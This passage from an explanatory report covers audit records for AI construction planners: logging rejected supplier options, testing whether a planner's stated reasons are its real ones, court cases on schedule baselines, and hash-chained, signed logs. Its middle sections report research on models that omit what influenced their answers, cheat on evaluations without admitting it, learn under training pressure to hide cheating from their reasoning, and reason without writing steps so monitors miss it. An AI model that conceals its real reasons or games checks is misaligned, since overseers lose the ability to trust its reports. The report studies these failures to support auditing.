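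Replanning also can't establish what happened when the planner made the plan. Krarup and colleagues note that their explanations can't directly address questions about the planning process. A replan in November may show that the second supplier was the worse choice on the planner's figures, even if the planner never opened the offer in March. Determining whether the planner rejected an option or overlooked it requires a record from the time.

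A language model used as the planner may change other parts of the schedule when it runs again, so the reviewer should keep everything else fixed and recalculate the network with the new supplier. The reviewer should also use the dates that the contractor expected at the time. The structure wasn't ready until day 90, so even with the second supplier the project would have finished on day 150, 20 days earlier than it did. At $20,000 a day, that saving equals the price of the offer. Judged by the actual dates, the two choices look equally good, but on the contractor's information at the tender, with 110 days for the first supplier, the offer was worth $200,000.

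### The entry for the second supplier

The entry for a rejected alternative has to state the assumption behind the rejection, and preferably the value at which the decision would reverse. A note saying only that the planner rejected the second supplier as too expensive would be almost useless, even if true.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which supplier provides the generator |
| Rejected option | Second supplier: 80 days, $400,000 more |
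| Origin | Written offer in the tender file |
| Outcome | Worse |
| Comparison | Both suppliers allow a finish on day 140; the first costs less |
| Assumption it rests on | The first supplier delivers in 70 days |
| Reverses if | The first supplier needs more than 100 days |
| Date | When the planner compared the two |

Software could use this entry to check every delivery time in the tender file against the 100-day limit and find the 110-day quotation. The entry also needs a link to the generator's assumption entry, so that the rejection comes up for review whenever somebody revises the 70-day assumption.

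The rejection could still have been right despite the quotation. Suppose the planner had thought the first supplier would take either 70 or 110 days, with probability *p* of 110. The offer's expected benefit is *p* × $600,000, which exceeds $400,000 only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A planner who put *p* at one-half would have been right, on expected cost, to refuse the offer and accept the risk of finishing late. The second supplier's 80 days is also only a promise, and there is no float to absorb a delay. A reviewer could accept such a decision, but only if the planner had written down the probability before anyone knew the actual delivery time.

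### How many options AI agents consider

Nobody seems to have counted how many options an AI planner considers for each decision in a schedule. The closest measurements, all from 2026, concern agents that diagnose faults, do research or delegate tasks. On the whole, they suggest that agents settle on an option too soon.

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined the step-by-step traces of research agents. In 53% of the traces, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it, and in 71% it never updated its beliefs. It revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) examined 6,596 experiments that agents chose before committing to a diagnosis. Of these, 24.1% could distinguish the true fault from an alternative, compared with 19.2% of experiments picked at random. The agents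 still came across distinguishing evidence in nearly every session, but then ran a median of 16 more experiments without using it properly. Similarly, the software retrieved the generator quotation, but no later step used it.

Even with two options, agents may not compare them for long. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent assigned each of 50 consecutive tasks to one of two other agents, one of which was better. Over 30 such runs, the language models tended to pick one agent within the first few rounds and stay with it, and it was frequently the worse one. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on diagnosing faults in cloud software. When a model fixed on one hypothesis early and neglected the others, it was at least 45% less likely to find the correct cause. Several of those models are small or old, so the effect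 may be a different size in the systems that contractors would use now.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested which action an agent would choose if it had to stop reasoning at successive points. The agents changed their preferred action 6.0 times on average before settling. In all but one of 753 decisions, the preference had settled before the agent announced its choice, typically about 500 tokens (word fragments) earlier. Agents may therefore consider more options than they report in their final statements, and a log based only on those statements would miss some of them. Separately, the reason an agent states may not be the real one.

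Repeating a run doesn't show how many options the agent weighed, either. Mehta and Datta (2026) point out in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* that agreement across runs can be high even when every run is wrong. An AI planner that chooses the first supplier in all ten runs may have compared the suppliers each time or not at all.

Developers can make agents keep better track of open items. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an ordinary planning agent moved from hypotheses to tests to evidence but never explicitly stated a belief and revised it. Under the paper's protocol, every hypothesis has a continuous record from proposal to verdict, and every change of belief cites a specific piece of evidence. An AI planner could keep the second supplier's offer open in the same way until it reaches one of the four outcomes.

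Similar international guidance appears in a consensus document from a scientific meeting on AI safety held in Singapore in May 2026. It advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including rejected plans. The passage doesn't specify what to record about a rejected plan. Taken literally, it might also leave out the second supplier's offer, because a planner could drop the offer while estimating durations and then build only one schedule, so there would be no rejected plan to log.

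### Weak alternatives and long lists

A planner that must list alternatives can invent bad ones. It could justify the first supplier by comparing it with a third that needs 200 days and charges twice as much. This need not be deliberate. Riddell and colleagues required three hypotheses for every fault and noticed that models often added hypotheses to reach three when they were confident in only one or two. Requiring three alternatives for every decision would probably fill the record with similar padding.

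The origin field gives some protection, because a reviewer can check that the offer exists. Replanning gives more, because the reviewer chooses the option and the planner can't select only weak alternatives. The break-even value also helps. The second supplier is the better choice if the first needs more than 100 days, which was a real possibility, but the invented supplier is worse under any plausible assumption, so a reviewer learns nothing about the choice from it.

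The planner can keep the log manageable by recording the rejected options for each decision instead of every rejected plan. This answers the other common complaint, that there are too many options to log. Thirty decisions with two options each produce 2³⁰ complete plans, more than a billion, but only thirty rejected options. Logging by decision loses options that work only in combination. For example, paying to finish the structure early achieves nothing while the generator takes 110 days, and getting the generator before day 80 gains nothing further unless the structure is also early. If the planner evaluated such a pair, it should record the pair as one option.

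Even thirty decisions is optimistic for a schedule with 8,000 activities, and Fischer and colleagues were probably right that a complete account of design reasoning is neither possible nor desirable. Many choices are trivial, and any competent builder would make them the same way. A workable rule is to keep a full entry for a rejected option if either of these conditions holds:

- Somebody other than the planner proposed it, for instance in a supplier's offer or a suggestion from the site team.
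- It would beat the chosen option if a recorded assumption took another value within its plausible range.

The second supplier's offer meets both conditions, given a range of 70 to 110 days for the first supplier. If the planner had missed the quotation and used a range of 65 to 75 days, the offer would fail the second condition, but the planner would still have to keep it because it came from outside.

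Other options need much less detail. One line is enough for each option the planner knew about but had no time to examine, including the reason it stopped. For the rest, the planner can record how many it discarded, what test it used, and where it searched. In the generator example, the third supplier, who hadn't replied by the deadline, would get one line. The temporary generator would get none, but a reviewer could see from the list of searches that the planner had looked only for generators to buy.

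## Whether the recorded reasons are the real reasons

Suppose the AI planner had written "average of twelve past deliveries" beside the 70 days as its reason. The statement is true, but the contract requires completion by day 140, which rules out any generator that takes more than 80 days, and the task description in the planner's prompt may have included that date. The planner might have picked 70 because it kept the schedule within the contract, and cited the average because it was available. Human bid teams also have a motive to choose durations that fit the contract.

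An explanation of a choice identifies what caused it, while a justification supports the choice whether or not that support played any part in making it. The average is a justification for the 70 days, though perhaps a weak one, whether or not it influenced the planner. It explains the 70 days only if it did. Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it influenced the choice.

A reviewer can use the justification to judge whether 70 days was reasonable, but needs the explanation to find out whether the planner overlooked the quotation or adjusted the figure to fit the deadline.

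### Questioning the planner afterwards

A delay analyst can ask a human scheduler why the plan allows 70 days. The scheduler may remember a phone call to the supplier, and the analyst can compare that account with emails and colleagues' recollections.

People are unreliable judges of why they make their choices. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. A scheduler who sincerely cites past deliveries may likewise have been influenced by the deadline.

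An AI planner has the additional problem that a language model normally keeps no memory of an earlier run. If a reviewer asks it in November about a plan from March, it has only the text the reviewer supplies and writes a new answer that fits that text.

A model can give the wrong reason for a choice even when asked right after making it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared almost every time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's written reasoning giving a reason to leave him out, such as that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. Across 50 such questions, each run 100 times, the expected name appeared 56 to 93 percentage points less often, depending on the model and the inserted sentence.

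The researchers then asked each model why it had left the name out. When the inserted reason was plausible, the three models disclosed it in 14%, 35% and 71% of cases. When the reason was a declared hatred of humans, they disclosed it in 1%, 5% and 18%. When they didn't disclose the inserted reason, they tended to give a more respectable one, such as wanting to cover several fields. The scoring was strict, so the true rates may be higher, and inserting a thought is an artificial way to cause a choice. But it let Hao and colleagues compare the answers with a known cause, which a reviewer of a real plan can't do.

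The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models that broke the rules of its tests did not consistently acknowledge the attempt when asked. Often they had not written about it beforehand either. One of the models, Opus 4.7, adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the cheating.

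A reviewer can also rerun the planner, but the result may differ. In *AI in Forensic Schedule Analysis*, Hall warns delay analysts about this problem in their own AI tools, because opposing lawyers can ask them to reproduce their results. That demand is reasonable for an expert's calculation but too strict for a planner, since no one expects a human scheduler to produce the same 8,000 durations twice. Developers can reduce the variation by fixing the random seed and setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. An identical rerun then helps confirm that the recorded input produced the recorded plan, but it doesn't show which part of the input mattered.

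If the developer has withdrawn the model, the reviewer can't rerun it. A newer model from the same company might return 110 days, but that would be evidence about the newer model.

| The reviewer's question | If the model is still available | If the developer has withdrawn it |
|---|---|---|
| What supports 70 days? | The model can suggest reasons for the reviewer to check | Another model or a human expert can do the same |
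| Would the planner choose 70 again? | Repeated runs give a rate | Only earlier reruns can answer this |
| Does the quotation affect its choice? | Runs with and without the quotation give an estimate | Only earlier tests can answer this |
| Why did it choose 70 in March? | The March record and reruns give partial evidence | Only the March record and earlier tests remain |

### How often models leave out a cause

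The reasoning a model writes before its answer, called its chain of thought, seems a better source than a later interview because it comes before the choice, but it can leave out what influenced that choice. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it pointed to, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was, if anything, longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a reviewer can't assume that a detailed account is faithful.

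Young ran the same kind of test on 12 openly available models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The exact figures depend on how the cases are scored. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

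A contractor that keeps only the planner's final answer will lose some of the acknowledgements of what influenced the plan. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a companion study of 10,506 cases in which models followed misleading hints, Young (2026) found that the answer did not acknowledge the hint in more than half of the cases. In 11.8% of cases, neither the answer nor the reasoning acknowledged it. With some commercial models, the contractor may be unable to keep the full reasoning. Hao and colleagues left closed models out of their experiment because outsiders cannot see it.

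These rates come from exam questions with planted hints, and no one seems to have measured them for durations in a schedule. They can still help a reviewer decide how much to read into silence. Suppose the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the contract date influenced the 70 days or that it didn't, and that the planner never mentions an influence that was absent. The planner's reasoning does not mention the date. If the planner acknowledges real influences 25% of the time, the probability that the date influenced the figure is now

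(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

So the silence lowers the probability only from 50% to 43%. With an acknowledgement rate of 90%, the same silence would lower it to about 9%. The reviewer therefore needs an acknowledgement rate for the model that made the plan, preferably for this kind of decision.

### Reasoning that models do not write down

A cause can also be missing from the text because the model did that part of the work without writing it down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, November 2026) measured how well models solve problems with no written reasoning. They improved at this as the first stage of training made the underlying model better at predicting text, and some architecture changes improved it further. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects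 more evidence for the link with text prediction. Developers want better prediction for its own sake, so models will probably keep getting better at solving problems without written reasoning.

AISI reported in December that AI models' ability to reason without writing out steps has already advanced a long way. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which covers a wider range of tasks, gives a separate estimate of probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is quite uncertain because the model solved nearly everything in the test.

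A person would need perhaps a minute to choose between an average of 70 days and a quotation of 110. If the mathematics results carry over to this kind of choice, a current model can make it without writing anything, and whatever it does write may be incidental to the decision.

Researchers have also tested whether models can keep chosen content out of their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported tests of 13 models on instructions such as avoiding certain keywords while reasoning. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. By December, AISI found recent models better at leaving out specified content, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which presents the AISI results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude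 that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

The models in these tests were explicitly told to omit something, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Instructed omissions still matter for baselines, because a software vendor or a bid team could tell the planner not to discuss the contract date, perhaps only to keep the output tidy. A reviewer should therefore read the planner's full instructions before drawing conclusions from what its recorded reasons leave out.

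### How training can make reasons less faithful

Developers use reinforcement learning to train many of these models. The model produces many outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a vendor trains a planner this way, and the grader also reads the reasons. It rewards schedules that meet the contract date and deducts points whenever a reason mentions fitting a duration to that date. The planner could avoid the deduction by estimating durations independently, but then some schedules would miss the date and score lower. It scores higher if it keeps fitting durations to the date and stops mentioning it, so training can produce this behavior without anyone intending it.

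Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) summarises an experiment of this kind that OpenAI ran in 2025. The researchers penalised a model in training when its written reasoning mentioned cheating on a task. The model cheated less often but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

Models may leave out their real reasons even without a penalty on the text. Chen and colleagues also studied models that learned during training to exploit hints for reward, and Young reports that these models mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct outcomes alone made their reasoning only modestly more faithful, and the improvement levelled off.

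Other results are more encouraging. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning did not materially reduce how much an observer could learn from a model's reasoning. In OpenAI's March 2026 study, more reinforcement learning made one small model much less able to control its reasoning, but OpenAI found in November that it can also increase that control. The effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards.

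Developers can also train models to give better reasons. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much the reasoning helps to predict that output. They used three models whose reasoning had been degraded by earlier training, in one case training against a monitor, and the reasoning became easier to monitor in all three. This would help with a planner, but a reason can predict a choice without having caused it. A planner that always wrote "past average" when it chose 70 days and "supplier's quotation" when it chose 110 would score well on this measure, even if it always made the choice based on the deadline.

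OpenAI has committed to not training directly on the written reasoning of its most advanced models. A construction software vendor should be equally careful with user feedback. If schedulers rate each reason and the vendor trains the planner on those ratings, the planner will learn to write reasons that schedulers like.

### The argument that the record is worthless

Someone who has read these experiments might argue as follows:

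1. A record of unfaithful reasons misleads the reviewer.
2. An AI planner's reasons are sometimes unfaithful.
3. So the record is worthless.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because some of the stated reasons are faithful. The argument is stronger if it adds that the reviewer can't tell which ones are, and so can't rely on any of them. That is a serious objection to using a stated reason as proof of what caused a choice. It is a much weaker objection to using the rest of the plan record, because the twelve rows of purchase history, the prompt and the log of the search that found the quotation don't depend on the planner's account of its own reasoning.

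Unreliable reasons can still be useful evidence. In the OpenAI research that Naru News describes, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60% of one kind of cheating, and a monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%. If the planner writes that it will use 70 days because 110 would miss the contract date, a reviewer has reason to investigate, though the absence of such a sentence proves little.

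The first premise can also be challenged. An unfaithful reason misleads a reviewer who takes it as an explanation of what caused the choice, but a reviewer can instead treat it as a justification and check it against the facts. Research on planning already works this way. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave language models planning tasks in ordinary English. Each task had a hidden formal model that specified what every action required and changed. Software checked each step of a plan against that model and ignored the planner's stated reasons, so a plan could be valid even if the reasons for it were nonsense.

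For much of a schedule this reply is good enough. A reviewer can recalculate the critical path, recount the twelve deliveries and confirm that their average is 70 days. But the planner has to forecast the delivery time of a generator that nobody has ordered yet, because no formal model contains it, and there may be good evidence for several forecasts. Here the average supports 70 days and the quotation supports 110. A planner that wants to meet a deadline can choose the figure first and then find a true statement to support it. Checking that statement won't reveal the evidence it omits, so the reviewer also has to search the tender file for figures that conflict with the chosen one.

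The reply fails altogether when the dispute is about the cause. If the contractor wants its software vendor to share the loss, it matters whether the software dropped the quotation or the model gave it too little weight. If the customer alleges that the contractor knowingly promised an impossible date, a sound justification for 70 days isn't a complete answer. And an engineer who repairs the planner based on a false explanation, for instance by cleaning up the purchase history, will leave the real fault in place for the next project.

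The record can show whether a choice was defensible, but the AI planner's stated reason is weak evidence of why it made that choice unless other evidence confirms it.

### SEC v. Chenery and reasons given at the time

American courts face a related problem when they review decisions by government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), a utility company needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganise, and its managers had bought shares during the reorganisation. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other holders because, it said, earlier court decisions forbade such dealings. The Supreme Court read those decisions differently. The SEC also defended its order in court by appealing to its own experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider this argument, holding that a court must judge an agency's order on the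 grounds the agency gave when making it. The SEC reconsidered, reached the same result on the basis of its experience and the statute, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

If a tribunal applied this rule to the generator, it would judge the 70 days by the recorded reason, "average of twelve past deliveries", and disregard any better reason the contractor's lawyers thought of later. The rule doesn't bind private contractors, and for some questions it would be too strict. An expert who replaces an unrealistic plan with a credible one, as *Castle Trustee* allows, may need reasons that nobody wrote down at the time. But when a contractor claims that it considered something, a reason that first appears after the dispute has begun deserves little weight, and so does one that the AI planner gives in a later interview.

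*Chenery* protects against hindsight, but a reason given at the time can still be false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence before him could support adding the question, but it sent the decision back because it found, in effect, that his explanation was false. Other documents indicated that he had wanted the question from early on and had looked for a department to request it.

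An AI planner can invent a reason within seconds of choosing a figure, so an early date on a recorded reason is weaker evidence that the reason is real than it would be for a person. The contractor can partly make up for this when it approves the baseline. If the person who signs reads and accepts the average as the reason for the 70 days, and records that acceptance, then the average is a real reason for the approval, even if something else led the model to the figure. An approver could do this for the assumptions the planner ranks highest.

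### Running the planner with and without the quotation

Changing the input and comparing the results gives better evidence of a cause than asking the planner. The provenance graph for the 70 days shows that the quotation never reached the model, which already rules it out as a cause. Suppose instead that the prompt contained the quotation and the planner wrote: "Quotation appears padded; used past average." A contractor can test that reason by running the duration step many times on different versions of the prompt, keeping the model, settings and everything else the same. The figures below are invented.

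| Version of the prompt, 100 runs each | Runs choosing 70 days | Runs choosing 110 days |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation removed | 95 | 5 |
| Original prompt, with the quotation | 65 | 35 |
| Quotation marked as a binding delivery date | 20 | 80 |
| Original prompt, contract date moved from day 140 to day 180 | 30 | 70 |

Removing the quotation raises the share of runs that choose 70 days from 65% to 95%, a difference of 30 percentage points. Chance could account for part of this. The standard error, which measures the likely size of the chance variation, is

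√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100 + 0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 100) = 0.052

or about 5 points, so the true difference probably lies between 20 and 40 points. The quotation does influence this planner. With only ten runs of each version, the margin would be about 32 points either way, and the same difference could be an accident.

The contractor should compare the whole spread of durations instead of the averages. When the prompt includes the quotation, the average is 84 days, which no run produced.

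Identical results in the first two rows could have meant either that the planner ignored the quotation or that it read the quotation and dismissed it as padded, since it would choose 70 days in both versions either way. The version with a binding quotation distinguishes these cases. A planner that ignores quotations should still choose 70 days, while one that suspects padding has less reason to do so when the supplier is bound to the date. The share choosing 70 falls to 20% in that version, which fits the stated reason.

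The last row casts doubt on it. A later contract date doesn't change when the generator arrives, yet it cuts the number of runs that choose 70 days from 65 to 30. If the later date only moved runs from 70 days to 110, the deadline evidently affected the estimate in about 35 of the 65 runs. Suppose the written reasoning mentions the contract date in five of the 65. It then mentions the deadline in at most 5 of the roughly 35 runs the deadline affected, or 14%. Chen and colleagues measured the same kind of rate using hints, but this one is specific to this planner and this decision.

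These runs are separate from the one that produced the baseline, so the test can only estimate how likely it is that the deadline influenced the planner's 70-day figure in March. Changing a document can also have side effects, because a binding quotation might make a model more cautious about everything in the prompt.

Running the four versions takes 400 model calls for a single duration, so this test is also practical only for the top-ranked assumptions. If the contractor runs it before signing, the result can still change the plan. In this example, the approver would learn that 35 of the 100 runs on the original prompt produce a duration that makes the project 30 days late.

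## Fixing the version and date of the plan and its record

After the generator arrives on day 110, anyone can think of a good reason for having expected it on day 70, or claim to have expected day 110 all along. A reviewer therefore needs to know which version of the schedule the parties agreed on and which parts of the plan record existed before anyone knew the outcome.

Suppose the contractor's files contain two schedules from the tender period. In one, the AI planner used the supplier's quotation, and the project finishes on day 170. In the other, it used the average, and the project finishes on day 140. Four of the six methods of delay analysis give the contractor 10 extra days for the late handover if the 140-day schedule was the baseline, but none does if it was the 170-day schedule. Each side's expert therefore has a reason to prefer one of the files, and the labels may not show which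 was the baseline. In *Obrascon v Gibraltar* (2014), which HKA describe, the experts agreed on a baseline labelled "rev2 planning March 09_v01", which seems to contain two version numbers.

### Disputes over versions and dates

In *Grupo Hotelero Urvasco v Carey Value Added* (2013), a hotel group and the company financing its London development argued over whether the work could have been complete by 30 April 2009. Both scheduling experts considered the baseline important but chose different ones. Mr Justice Blair accepted revision 15 of the project manager's long-term plan, from September 2006, and found that the financing company's expert had used an incomplete draft. The judge had already decided the case on other grounds, so the choice of version did not affect the outcome, but it easily could have. Revision 17, a draft of 23 April 2008, had a target date of January 2009, while revision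 18, a draft from one week later, had 20 March.

The judge also had to choose between two budgets. The hotel group relied on an "April 2008" budget of £112.45 million to show that it could have afforded to finish the building. The project manager had produced that budget in January 2010, after the litigation began, from information he was said to have collected in April 2008. The judge preferred the £118.67 million figure in a budget the manager had sent out in September 2008, even though that document was formally a draft. A draft can be good evidence of what people expected at the time if there is proof of when it was written.

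In *Mega Construction v. United States* (1993), a contractor claimed 272 days of delay on a post office in California. Its expert based his analysis on the contractor's bar chart without knowing whether it was the original or a later revision. The contractor's president could say only that he believed it matched the original. The court wanted a starting point that showed how and when the contractor had first intended to do each phase of the work. The uncertainty about the chart's version was one of several defects in the analysis. Another was that the chart had no links between tasks, so it could not establish a critical path.

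Sometimes no complete early version exists. HKA describe *Edwin J. Dobson v Rutgers* (1978), in which the schedule was still growing six months into the project. The contractor had left out the procurement of some materials and equipment, and the court considered the schedule fit to measure delay only from its third update. That schedule can't show what the contractor originally planned for the first six months. For the generator, those six months would cover the whole delivery period.

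### Drafts, updates and revised baselines

| Version | What it is | Example | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | A version that nobody with authority has approved | A tender schedule with 110 days for the generator | What the planner considered |
| Approved baseline | The version the parties agreed to measure performance against | 70 days for the generator, finish on day 140 | How late the work was |
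| Update | The current schedule with actual progress and new forecasts; the baseline stays the same | The day 30 update, with a forecast finish on day 150 | What people knew on day 30 |
| Revised baseline | A later version that the parties approve as the new measure | 110 days for the generator, finish on day 170 | What the parties agreed to after the change |

A change-control log connects these versions. GAO tells auditors to ask for the current log and warns that, without controlled changes, people may work from different versions of the schedule and report variances wrongly. It doesn't prescribe the fields of an entry, but five seem essential:

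| Field | Entry for the generator |
|---|---|
| Old value | 70 days; forecast finish on day 150 |
| New value | 110 days; forecast finish on day 170 |
| Reason | The supplier's letter of day 63 confirms delivery on day 110 |
| Approver | The customer's project manager, who accepts the new baseline but grants no extension of time |
| Date | Proposed on day 64, approved on day 65 |

The approver should state what the approval covers. Otherwise the contractor might later argue that the customer also agreed to move the completion date when it accepted a finish on day 170.

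The log should also list who received each version. *Blake Construction Co. v. C. J. Coakley Co* (Kern, 1981) describes a subcontract that required a fireproofing firm to follow the main contractor's progress schedules and allowed it to request extra time in writing. The main contractor never supplied a schedule, so the trial court held that the firm did not have to put its request in writing.

### What repeated re-baselining can hide

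Suppose the parties revise the baseline twice, moving the finish to day 150 after the late handover and to day 170 after the supplier's letter. The work then finishes on day 170, on time according to the latest baseline. That version has site preparation starting on day 10 and allows 110 days for the generator. A reviewer with only that version would see neither the customer's delay nor the contractor's, and would have no reason to investigate.

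Parties often have good reason to revise a baseline. Kern writes of large construction projects that "even the most painstaking planning frequently turns out to be mere conjecture", and a plan that no longer resembles the work is a poor guide for the people doing it. The remedy is to keep every approved baseline and report delay against both the first and the latest.

An AI planner could produce a new schedule every day, which makes gradual changes easier to miss. Suppose it adds one day to the generator's 70-day duration each day for 40 days, bringing it to 110 days, and the contract requires approval for any change of more than five days. If the software compares each schedule with the previous day's, none of the increases needs approval. If it compares each schedule with the approved baseline, approval is required on the sixth day, when the duration is 76 days and the generator still has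 float.

Some daily changes may also have no cause outside the model. Models can return a different schedule when only the wording of a problem changes, so a planner might alter a duration on a day when nothing happened on site. The software should keep the previous value unless the planner can cite a new document or event as the reason.

With those two rules, frequent replanning would help a reviewer. The project manager in *Grupo Hotelero* issued a six-week plan every fortnight. The financing company's own expert accepted that its surveyors could combine those plans with site visits to judge whether the completion date was achievable. Daily updates would show more precisely when the contractor should have realised that the generator would be late. However, only people with authority under the contract should be able to turn an update into a revised baseline.

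### How a hash chain exposes a changed duration

The contractor keeps most of these files and could alter them. A hash function makes alterations detectable by turning a file of any size into a short code, its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a code usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

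If the parties in *Mega Construction* had recorded a hash of the original chart's computer file, the expert could have checked within seconds whether he had the right version. He would have needed the exact file, because opening and resaving a schedule can change its hash even if every duration stays the same.

A hash chain protects a whole log. The software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. A toy version can multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the entry, and keep the last three digits. The chain below starts from 1.

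| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash | Hash if 70 becomes 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The planner estimates the generator's duration | 70 | 7 × 1 + 70 = 77 | 077 | 117 |
| 2. The approver accepts the finish date | 140 | 7 × 77 + 140 = 679 | 679 | 959 |
| 3. The customer hands over the site | 10 | 7 × 679 + 10 = 4,763 | 763 | 723 |

If somebody changes the 70 to 110 in November, a reviewer who recalculates the first hash gets 117, but the log still contains 077. If the person also changes that hash to 117, the second entry's hash no longer matches, because it depends on 077. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate every later hash, and the chain then ends in 723 instead of 763. Only a reviewer who has the 763 from a source outside the log will notice.

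The toy function is easy to cheat, because changing the handover from day 10 to day 50 would bring the last hash back to 763. With SHA-256, finding a change that restores the hash is impractical.

In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a real hash chain for records of AI-assisted work. In 2,000 trials, a program edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry, and recalculating the chain revealed every change. But a plain chain doesn't reveal that entries have been removed from its end. If somebody removes the third and last entry from the example, the remaining hashes, 077 and 679, are still correct. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which deletions from the end of a signed log went undetected because nothing recorded how long the log should be. The parties should therefore record the number of entries along with the last hash.

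A digital signature connects the last hash to a person or organisation. The signer has two linked keys, a private one they keep secret and a public one anyone may have. Software uses the private key to produce a signature for the hash 763, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that hash. The signature does not prove when they signed, because the date comes from the signer's own computer.

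A trusted timestamp supplies the date in four steps:

1. The contractor sends the last hash to an independent timestamping service. The service doesn't need to see the plan.
2. The service adds the time from its own clock.
3. It signs the hash and the time together and returns the result.
4. Later, a reviewer checks the service's signature and recalculates the chain.

The reviewer then knows that the log existed in this form by the stated time. A January 2010 timestamp on the "April 2008" budget would have proved only that the document existed by that date.

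A timestamp doesn't prove that the log was the only one. A contractor could obtain timestamps for two logs in March, one with 70 days and one with 110, and then in November produce whichever helped its case. To prevent this, the contractor has to commit to one log in front of the customer when they sign.

### Levels of protection and their cost

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks the protection of an AI agent's records on a four-level scale, as part of a framework for auditing agents.

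| Level | Protection | If somebody tries to change 70 to 110 later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing reveals the change |
| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | The reviewer has to trust the storage system, because the entries contain no proof of their own |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Recalculation reveals the change, unless the person has rebuilt the rest of the chain |
| 3 | Signed | A rebuilt chain also needs new signatures, and therefore the private key |

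Few tools reach the upper levels. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had any cryptographic or other tamper-evident protection. A contractor also can't protect a log retroactively. If it signs an unprotected log in November, the signature protects the log from then on but doesn't show that nobody changed it between March and November.

Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, a tool from their own group. Whenever an AI agent tries to use another program, Aegis intercepts the call, checks its contents against a set of rules, and writes a signed and chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. They put a typical language model response at 1 to 30 seconds. The delay includes the whole check of the call, so hashing and signing account for only part of it.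 Nakrani measured about 22 microseconds per entry for a log with a hash chain but no signatures.

A schedule with 8,000 activities and one checked call for each would take 8,000 × 0.0083 = 66 seconds longer. This estimate relies on developers' measurements of their own tools, none of which involved a scheduling system. But even a delay ten times as long would hardly matter for a plan that determines who pays for months of work.

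### Joining the planner's steps to people's approvals

A log of what the software did doesn't show who accepted the result. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording both in a single chained log. They give the example of a bank whose mortgage chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable loan. Investigators need to know which model and prompt were in use that day and who had approved them. In many organisations, they would have to piece this together from configuration files, software logs and emails.

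Under the proposal, software automatically records technical events, such as a new dataset, an evaluation or a change of settings. People add three kinds of entry:

- an approval, for example of a model version
- a waiver, which permits a departure from the normal rules for a limited time or purpose
- an attestation, a statement that something is true, such as that an evaluation is complete

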